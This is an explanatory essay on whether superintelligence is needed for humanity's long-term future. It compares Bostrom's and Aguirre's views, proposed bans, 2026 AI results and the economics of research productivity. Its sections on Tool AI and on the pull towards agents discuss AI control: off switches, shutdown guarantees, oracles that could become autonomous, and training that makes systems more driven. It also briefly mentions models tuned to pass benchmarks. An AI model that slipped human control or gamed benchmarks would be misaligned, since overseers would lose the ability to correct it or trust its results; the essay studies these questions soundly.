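# Is superintelligence necessary for humanity to realize its long-term potential?

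## What does it mean for superintelligence to be necessary?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build one. Most of the public argument is about whether they can do so safely, and how soon. A separate question is whether humanity could have a very good long-run future without superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that it could. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks that AI tools under firm human control could deliver most of what people hope to get from superintelligence. This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how hard it is to cure ageing. It also comes from the word "necessary", which covers at least four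 different claims, and people often argue for one of them and then conclude another.

### The basic terms

Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), covers any mind that outperforms people by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". The mind need not be a machine, so a person who had raised their own abilities far enough would also count. But Bostrom's best-known claims about the future concern machine superintelligence, so a great future built by enhanced people would be a counterexample to those claims even if the people became superintelligent.

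Campaigners define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, requires only that the AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that narrowly beat every human at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. The broader definition makes it easier to show that superintelligence is necessary, because more of the useful systems count as superintelligence. A ban based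 on it would also prohibit more of those systems.

Humanity's long-term potential means the best futures that are physically and practically open to humanity and its descendants. Writers often connect it with technological maturity, the state of having developed nearly all the technology that physics allows. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of this potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides such catastrophes into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; reaching maturity in an irredeemably flawed form; and reaching maturity well but later ruining what was achieved. Because the loss must be permanent, even a total collapse of present civilisation might not qualify, Bostrom told UnHerd's Florence Read in November 2023, since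 another civilisation could rise hundreds or thousands of years later.

The question matters because, if technological maturity requires superintelligence, a humanity that permanently gives up superintelligence will never reach maturity. In Bostrom's classification, that would be permanent stagnation, which is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is, even if everyone lived comfortably for a million years.

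Whether the loss would be drastic is debatable. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most ethical views prioritize preventing extinction, while the priority they give to preventing stagnation depends on what they count as desirable development and how much they value it. Stopping at a healthy, free and peaceful Earth would be a small loss to someone who thinks that is most of what is worth having, but a nearly total one to someone who measures the future by the number of good lives that could be lived across many galaxies. So whether superintelligence is necessary depends on the goal, and two people who agree on every fact about technology can still disagree about whether humanity has missed its potential.

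### Four claims in one word

The strongest claim is that superintelligence is physically necessary, meaning that no mind below superintelligence, and no organisation of such minds, could reach the goal under the laws of nature, however long they worked. A single feasible route refutes this claim, whether or not people would take it. The claim is hard to defend for a cure or a spacecraft, because large organisations already build things that no single member fully understands, and they can keep working for generations. It is easier to defend for goods that consist in the existence of superhuman minds, if such goods exist.

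In a weaker, practical sense, superintelligence is necessary if people could reach the goal without it but never would. The research might take more effort than any society will fund, or institutions might decay before the work is done. Evidence about rates therefore matters, especially evidence about research productivity, which is the growth in ideas or technology per unit of research effort. Describing a possible route to the goal doesn't show that people would follow it to the end.

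In his most quoted statement, a video caption on Big Think's *Nick Bostrom* page, Bostrom says that "all the plausible paths" to a very good future run through machine superintelligence "at some point". This claim covers only plausible paths, so there could still be paths without superintelligence that physics permits but nobody should expect humanity to take. "At some point" sets no date, so the claim is also compatible with a long wait.

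Superintelligence could also be necessary in the sense that, without it, humanity would reach its potential too late for anyone alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases a model of when to launch superintelligence on this concern, noting that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. How much this matters depends on one's ethics. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now or will exist anyway, a cure for ageing that arrives in 300 years does nothing for the billions who will have died by then. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, the delay is a real loss, but a small one compared with losing the whole future. Bostrom explicitly adopts the person-affecting view for that paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

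The last claim is that humanity needs superintelligence to survive, because without it something else would probably destroy humanity before it could realize its potential. Bostrom gave Read an argument of this type about the order in which technologies arrive. A civilisation that develops advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligence has to survive three dangerous transitions. If it develops superintelligence first, it still has to survive that transition, but Bostrom thinks the AI would then handle the other two. The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. It also depends on how much preparation time would be lost if AI arrived early, which Bostrom concedes is a complication.

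The longer humanity takes to realize its potential, the more time there is for a catastrophe to prevent it. Suppose the route without superintelligence takes *T* years and the chance of existential catastrophe stays at *r* in each of them. The chance of completing the route is then (1 − *r*)^*T*. For a route of a thousand years, this is about 37 per cent if the annual risk is one in a thousand, and about 90 per cent if it is one in ten thousand. These numbers are only illustrations, but people who agree about how fast science moves can still disagree about whether humanity can safely go slowly, because they may estimate *r* differently. The risk also might not have to stay constant. If people could reach existential security, a state in which the risk is very low and stays low, a slow route would lose most of its danger.

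Arguments go wrong when they start from one of these claims and end with another. For example, even if nearly everyone now alive will die before ordinary medicine defeats ageing, it doesn't follow that humanity can't defeat ageing without superintelligence, or that giving up superintelligence means giving up long lives for ever. People born in 2300 might still live for a thousand years without its help. The same mistake can make superintelligence seem unnecessary and a ban seem harmless. If no law of physics stops human scientists from defeating ageing, then superintelligence isn't physically necessary for doing so, but people may still never finish the work without it. Even if they did, the ban would have harmed everyone who died waiting.

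"Everyone dies" has two meanings in this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, meaning that humanity would go extinct. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, meaning that each person now living will die in the ordinary way while their descendants carry on. His reply supports the claim that superintelligence is necessary for people now living. It is not a forecast of extinction, although he does think the other risks to humanity will grow.

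### What could stand in for superintelligence

Whether superintelligence is necessary depends on what else is available. Four alternatives cover most of the possibilities.

The baseline is science led by people, in which human researchers use instruments and ordinary software and work through institutions that might improve. Narrow AI, such as the programs that beat every human at Go, may be superhuman at one kind of task but cannot act outside it. General AI below superintelligence works across many domains without greatly exceeding the best human experts in nearly all of them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude roughly in this category, writing that they matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks and experts in some fields. Enhanced humans are people who have raised their cognitive ability by genetic, medical or technical means.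 A society could use all four together, so a defender of necessity must show that the combination fails, not just that each one fails alone.

Aguirre's preferred category, Tool AI, cuts across these categories. He describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Tool AI is AI that people keep under control by never combining all three. A superhuman program that only designs proteins is Tool AI, and so is a modest general assistant that acts on instructions. A system that had superhuman ability in every field but no autonomy, and only answered questions, might also count as Tool AI. It would still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which does not require autonomy. If it cured ageing, that would be an achievement of superintelligence, even if people called the system a tool.

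A ban on superintelligence may also take away some of the alternatives to it. Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, which would rule out even autonomous systems that only match the best human experts in every field. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop development earlier, before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, because they fear such AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence. The treaty prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so new runs of that size would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and better methods discovered before the treaty took effect would let runs under the limit produce more capable models than they do today.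 But the treaty also restricts research into such methods, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among its drawbacks.

This makes "a world without superintelligence" ambiguous. It could mean a world where people have large numbers of general AIs as capable as the best human experts and have chosen only not to build superintelligence. It could also mean a world where general AI stays close to its level on the day of the treaty. Evidence that AI short of superintelligence could do most of what is needed to realize humanity's potential applies to the first world, and a critic of bans may fairly ask which one a ban would produce.

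### Giving it up for good, or for a time

Relinquishment is a decision not to build a technology, either for good or until stated conditions are met. The modern debate about it goes back to *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 Wired essay by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could give anyone with the right knowledge the means of mass destruction. He considered escape into space and technical shields against each danger, and rejected both. The only realistic alternative he saw was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

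Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States abandoned their development unilaterally, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. This shows that states can give up a whole class of technology. It is weaker evidence of how much is lost by doing so, since few people regret giving up biological weapons, whereas the technologies that worried Joy have obvious peaceful uses, as he pointed out when he discussed how hard it would be to verify compliance. He also questioned how large the loss would be, writing that near immortality is not the only possible utopian dream.

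The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered later that year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that these developments are inevitable and that the right response is ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Inevitability differs from necessity, though the two often appear together in this debate. People may be unable to stop a technology they could do without, or fail to build one they badly need.

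Permanent and temporary relinquishment face different objections. If superintelligence is physically or practically necessary for a very good future, a permanent ban would prevent that future, while a fifty-year ban would delay it by fifty years and expose humanity to whatever risks arise in the meantime. The difference matters less for necessity for the living, because to an eighty-year-old a fifty-year ban is as final as a permanent one. Necessity for survival is an intermediate case, because waiting becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts.

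All of this assumes that a temporary ban would end. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a "de facto permaban" without anybody choosing it. Suppose the people who control the launch date are never very old or very sick, so their own interests favour waiting a few decades. After that, a new group holds the same offices and has the same reasons to wait. Competition would normally break this cycle, because somebody impatient would go ahead. If one developer pauses while it is ahead, for instance, the pause ends when a rival catches up, but under a tight global ban there would be no rival.

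A ban has to be this tight to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They therefore want the ban enforced worldwide until people learn how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Their treaty would allow changes to the limits on training after it takes effect. But a ban that stops reckless developers from building superintelligence too early would also stop everyone from building it later, unless whoever controls the treaty decides to lift the ban.

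### Where the main positions fall

Bostrom combines practical necessity with necessity for survival, and in his 2026 paper adds necessity for the living. He told Read that it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI, and worried that public fear might lead to a permanent ban. A plan to wait a thousand years did not reassure him, because he thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long. He argues against giving up advanced AI permanently or delaying it for a very long time, but he still supports some caution. In the same interview he wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time, and in his later paper he favours moving quickly towards AGI and then, in many scenarios, pausing briefly before full deployment.

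Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly Bostrom's opposites on policy, but they largely agree with him that humanity should eventually build superintelligence. They disagree with him about the odds of surviving an early attempt. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call for a strictly enforced international ban on frontier AI. In another part, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. For the sick and the old they recommend biomedical research, narrow AI and the preservation of brains until medicine can revive them. This responds to the claim that people alive today need superintelligence, though the part about revival is speculative. Bostrom observes that the treaty they propose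 has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. A future can be very good and still lack something wonderful, so calling the absence of superintelligence a tragedy does not commit them to the view that it is practically necessary.

Aguirre most plainly denies that people need superintelligence to get the benefits its builders promise. He expects Tool AI to transform medicine, science and education, and thinks AI tools could produce the beneficial technologies that AGI might create. But he writes that humanity may eventually choose to develop more powerful and more independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely, and provided that humanity as a whole makes the decision.

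The Superintelligence Statement has far more supporters than any of these authors could claim. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 65,000 people had signed by the time the organisers sent that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. In form, this is temporary relinquishment, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense". But the conditions have no deadline, and the public could withhold its consent indefinitely even if scientists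 were satisfied.

The signatories do not agree on whether superintelligence is necessary, and the statement's wording does not require them to. In comments that Hardin collected, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio instead describes what researchers must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". As long as neither condition is met, Harari and Bengio can support the same policy. They would have to settle their difference only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to build.

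## How much can AI short of superintelligence do?

In his case for doing without superintelligence, Aguirre proposes a rule about which AI systems people may build and argues that those systems would be enough. He published it in March 2025, when the leading general models mostly answered questions. By late 2026, general models were working for long stretches without supervision, and one had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. These results support his view of how much AI can do before it becomes superintelligent, but some of the models that produced them seem to break his rule.

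### Aguirre's rule

Aguirre grades AI systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, with a test for each in an appendix to his essay. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, handles tasks its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks. By these tests, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but not general. Aguirre counted GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent.

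The requirements on developers increase with the number of strong properties a system has. Anyone may train a system with only one, but the developer of a system with two has to register with a national authority and pass independent safety audits before release. A system with autonomy and generality but without great intelligence might be a personal assistant that runs errands but is not an expert at anything. One with autonomy and intelligence in a narrow field might be a self-driving car. One with generality and intelligence but without autonomy is what writers on AI call an oracle, which answers hard questions on any subject and leaves people to act on the answers.

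A developer who wants to combine all three would need the authority's approval before training starts. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level and show that the system has an off switch nobody can remove. If the system did harm, the company would be liable whether or not it was at fault, and grossly negligent executives would be personally liable. The combination would still be legal under these rules, but Aguirre expects, or at least hopes, that companies will choose not to build such systems until they can really control them.

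Aguirre would also ban training a model with more than 10^27 operations, or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second, until an international agreement raised the limits. When he wrote, no company had used that much computation to train a model. His training cap is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so his world without superintelligence would probably contain much more capable AI than theirs.

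### Why tools might be enough

Within these limits, Aguirre claims, Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues partly that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody ever trained a larger one. Aguirre also points out that some of the most impressive results had come from narrow systems that needed little computation. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. People can decide which problems matter, since a narrow system can't. To improve nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are nuclear physicists already.

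Where one narrow tool is not enough, Aguirre would connect several with ordinary software, so that people can follow what each part does. No single part would come close to AGI, but the combined system could be highly general and highly capable. This is a strong reply to the objection that narrow tools can't handle problems that span several fields. But a combined system that greatly outperformed people in nearly every field would itself be a superintelligence.

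The "almost" is a large concession, because Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases and very long lives would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He replies that a cure is of little use to people whose society has collapsed, and that if AGI has benefits no tool can match, humanity can wait until it is safe and nearly everyone will still enjoy them. The argument for waiting works only on an impersonal view, because most people now alive would miss the benefits if the wait were long. Webb's estimate doesn't settle the long-run question either, since thirty years of growth would still leave humanity far from technological maturity.

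### Three related designs

Aguirre credits the idea of modular systems partly to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, AI is a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection can improve quickly even though no single system improves itself. Drexler expects the services eventually to reach superintelligent performance on nearly every task, so his model gives up very little capability by doing without a single agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. It is therefore a good argument that superintelligence need not be one mind, but weak support for the view that humanity can manage without superintelligence. Drexler also doesn't deny that people will build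 agents. In a passage quoted in the online post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose giving up much more. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without acting in it. One component would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Since even a forecast can influence events, people could ask the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist, so that an election prediction, for example, couldn't be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues argue that these probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't require an AI agent.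 People would still have to run the experiments and decide what to do with the results.

The proposal is a research plan that doesn't rule out eventually building superintelligence. Besides helping scientists, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. It could also help researchers build superintelligent systems more safely, a job that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

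Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to restrict AI mainly by subject. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that each work on a particular kind of problem and have limited autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis. He reports that Microsoft's system solved 85 per cent of the case challenges that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes, while human doctors solve about 20 per cent at best. Despite the name "humanist superintelligence", a system like this is narrow AI. Suleyman hopes the approach will deliver "almost all the benefits of AI", which is nearly what Aguirre promises.

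*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Business & Finance, 2026), a shorter version of Suleyman's essay, also rules out systems that can endlessly improve themselves and change their own purposes. Suleyman is less clear about whether he would give up generality, since he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and cope with daily life, and no narrow system could do all that.

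### What general models did in 2026

Aguirre's best examples of AI in science were narrow systems. In 2026 general models matched them in some fields and far surpassed them in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's general model, and said he guided the approach until Claude got well ahead of him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

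OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Less than two years earlier, by Aguirre's account, OpenAI's o3 was remarkable for scoring 25 per cent on the benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

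The evidence from biology is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to the same report, RFdiffusion, a model built only for protein design, had a 19 per cent success rate in its original paper. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

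A second experiment called for new sequences for the parts of six nanobodies, a type of small antibody, that bind to the target, and 128 of the 182 designs bound. OpenAI also ran a computational test in which a model has to build a protein around a given structural feature. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. So a narrow tool was probably still the better choice for this job in late 2026, as Aguirre would expect, though that may soon change.

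All this makes the results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more surprising. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, built a test from the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standard it applies to its employees. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The next month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, a big improvement for one month if the two rounds are comparable. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the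 most important findings.

This is probably partly because some work is much easier to check. Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question is well chosen. Hong and colleagues similarly note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to pass these benchmarks.

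The proof and the failed office work are most informative about necessity when considered together. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains, so a system that plans research less well than a small institute's staff is not superintelligent. If the Claude model behind the Riemann proof was similar to the ones Hong tested, AI short of superintelligence solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. The failure of the best human minds to reach a goal is therefore no longer enough reason to think it is too hard for such systems. The weaknesses Hong found are also largely in choosing and judging, which Aguirre wants people to keep doing. But this is evidence about single achievements. Whether AI at this level could keep science advancing for centuries also depends on research productivity, and a few months of spectacular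 results are weak evidence about that.

### Would Aguirre's rule allow these systems?

GPT-6 Astra is clearly general, and it is strongly intelligent by a test that Aguirre thought o3 had already passed. It also seems to be strongly autonomous. OpenAI advertises that it can install and test software autonomously and fix problems it sees on the screen. It scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use benchmark, spending roughly 40 minutes on each task. By Aguirre's definitions, then, Astra combines all three properties, so OpenAI would need approval before training it and a safety guarantee before selling it.

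In 2025 Aguirre could still describe the leading general models as tools. He said this was partly by design, but mainly because they weren't competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions. They have since become competent enough, and the description no longer fits them.

The 2026 results therefore support Tool AI only to the extent that the work didn't need all three properties. Protein design probably didn't need them all. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes, specialized software filled in the details, and laboratory tests showed which designs worked. A passive system that could run code might have done the same job, and so might a narrow one.

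The Riemann proof is a harder case. No person could have supervised 17 million lines as they were written, so producing them seems to be the kind of many-step task that makes a system strongly autonomous. Yet a model that can only submit proofs to a checker has few ways of hurting anyone. A rule based on where a system may act, as well as how long it can work alone, could allow this kind of autonomy while forbidding others. Aguirre's rule would allow it for a program that could only do mathematics. But Claude can do much more than that, and we don't yet know whether a narrow prover could have found the same proof.

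The proof also bears on whether anyone could supply the guarantees Aguirre asks for. He hopes developers will be able to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that people can always shut it down. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to extend them. AI has since written enormous formal proofs. But somebody still has to state precisely what the system must never do, and according to Bengio and colleagues, it is apparently impossible to write down the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Proving that people can always shut a system down is therefore much more promising than proving that it will behave well.

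### The pull from tools towards agents

Long before Aguirre, Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the classic description of a tool, using Google Maps as his example. Google Maps finds the best-scoring route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought the calculation could be separated from the action in nearly all software, so even a very general AI could run in "tool mode".

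The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that tool AIs are at a disadvantage to agents in two ways, one of them economic. People will pay more for a system that does a task than for one that only tells them how to do it. Having a person approve each step also slows the work. If human decisions take up half the time in a process, even software that did the rest instantly could at most double its speed.

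Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a program learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes. Finding the point to within an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) questions if the program can choose each one to halve the remaining interval. For an error of a thousandth, that is about a thousand random examples or ten chosen questions. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves of human players, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

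Much of this is right, but it is a weaker argument against Tool AI than it looks. Most of Gwern's examples of agency happen inside the computer, where a program chooses its training data or how long to think. AlphaGo never acted outside a Go board, and Aguirre lists it among the least worrying kinds of AI. Aguirre's essay also reports that models improved when developers used more reinforcement learning and let them reason for longer. GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions, and o3 scored 88 per cent. But people could still use o3 just to answer questions. A defender of Tool AI can also accept the claim that an agent is never worse than a tool. Superintelligence is necessary only if there is some goal that tools can't reach, and the superiority of agents doesn't show that there is one.

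The more serious difficulty is keeping a powerful tool from becoming autonomous. Aguirre admits in a note that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. His definition already counts such a system as autonomous if the change would be easy. The oracle, the most useful of the systems he allows, is therefore also the most likely to break his rule. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but either restriction would make the tool less useful.

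*Tools want to become agents*, an online post, describes how using a tool AI could turn it into an agent. If people ask it for the best plan using the resources they have, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their book, that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want that. They add that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. OpenAI's announcement of Astra supports the point about demand, since it tells users they can delegate tasks to the model with more confidence.

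So companies left to themselves probably won't stop at tools. Aguirre proposes using liability and licensing to make the dangerous combination so expensive that tools become the better business. Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than his, and says that only coordination between companies and governments can solve this. Both proposals depend on enforcement across borders. If enforcement failed, that would show at most that superintelligence is inevitable, not that it is necessary.

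Another reply is that people and AI will make faster progress in research together than AI would alone. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, on the grounds that human researchers and AI are good at different things. They do not present the partnership as permanent, since they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and their goal is superintelligence. Chess shows how such a partnership can end. Teams of a person and a program once played better than either alone, but from around 2007, by Gwern's account, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games.

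If people do become the slow part of research, keeping them involved will slow some fields much more than others. Suppose human decisions take 10 per cent of the time in a mathematics project, and AI could do everything else instantly. AI tools that left the decisions to people would make the project ten times as fast, while an agent that needed no human decisions would have no such limit. In a biology project, experiments might take 80 per cent of the time, human decisions 10 per cent, and work that AI could do instantly the other 10 per cent. Tools would then make the project about 1.1 times as fast and an agent 1.25 times, because neither would make cells grow faster. These percentages are invented, and a superintelligence might need fewer experiments, which would widen the gap between agents and tools.

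## Would science led by people slow to a halt?

Living standards in the United States have grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century, but the amount of research behind that growth has multiplied. If each advance takes more work than the last, people may eventually be unable to do enough of it, and science without superintelligence would stall far short of technological maturity. Superintelligence would then be practically necessary even if no law of physics required it. Economists have good evidence that steady growth takes more and more research, but they disagree about why, and the answer affects how much people could achieve over thousands of years.

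### How much harder research has become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is total research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of effective researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year.

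Their clearest example is Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace hardly changed after the early 1970s, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. In the working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) counted the chip industry's research in several ways and found increases of between 8 and 26 times, so research productivity fell a long way by any of these counts.

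Crops show a similar pattern with more variation. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, effective research on better corn and soybean seed rose about 23-fold, yet yields grew no faster. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the increase is only five- to sevenfold, and research productivity improved for cotton.

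Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of medical research by comparing years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so a field can become easier for a while before it becomes harder. Research productivity, measured by sales growth, also fell at 88 per cent of 469 listed companies with three decades of data, and on average it fell by a factor of nine.

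Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s effective research has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slipped, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average. These figures include the benefits of new fields. They are the paper's reply to the objection that progress comes from new fields, as when the electric motor removed the need for ever-better steam engines.

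All this depends on counting progress in percentages. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD, Clancy gives the example of corn between 1980 and 2008. Total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about the same amount each year, 1.5 bushels per acre, so percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year. Economists care about percentages because their models explain exponential growth, but a society trying to reach a fixed goal, such as a particular cure, doesn't need exponential growth.

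### The growth equation

Growth economists often describe the process with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *L* · *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *θ* is a constant for how effective they are. The exponent *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *θL*/*A*^(1−*φ*). If *φ* is 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If *φ* is lower, the same percentage growth takes more researchers as technology improves, and 1−*φ* measures how quickly that number rises. When 1−*φ* is 3, each 1 per cent gain in technology raises the number of researchers needed by about 3 per cent.

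Bloom and colleagues' working paper estimates 1−*φ* at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, and Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) uses about 3. The estimate for computer chips is only 0.2. Each improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder, but chips improved so much that research productivity still fell quickly.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by *A*^(−*φ*) and adding up over time gives a more useful form:

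(*A*/*A*₀)^(1−*φ*) = 1 + (1−*φ*) · *g* · *R*

*A*₀ is today's technology, *g* is today's growth rate and *R* is all the research people do from now on, counted in years of today's effort. The level of technology therefore depends only on the total amount of research, however people spread it over time. What happens in the long run depends on how *R* grows:

- If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, *R* grows exponentially, and technology ends up growing at *n*/(1−*φ*) a year.
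- If the number stays constant, *R* is just the number of years that have passed. Technology keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly.
- If the number shrinks at a steady rate *η*, *R* never exceeds 1/*η*. A research force that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will do only as much work in the whole of the future as today's force would do in a century, so technology levels off.

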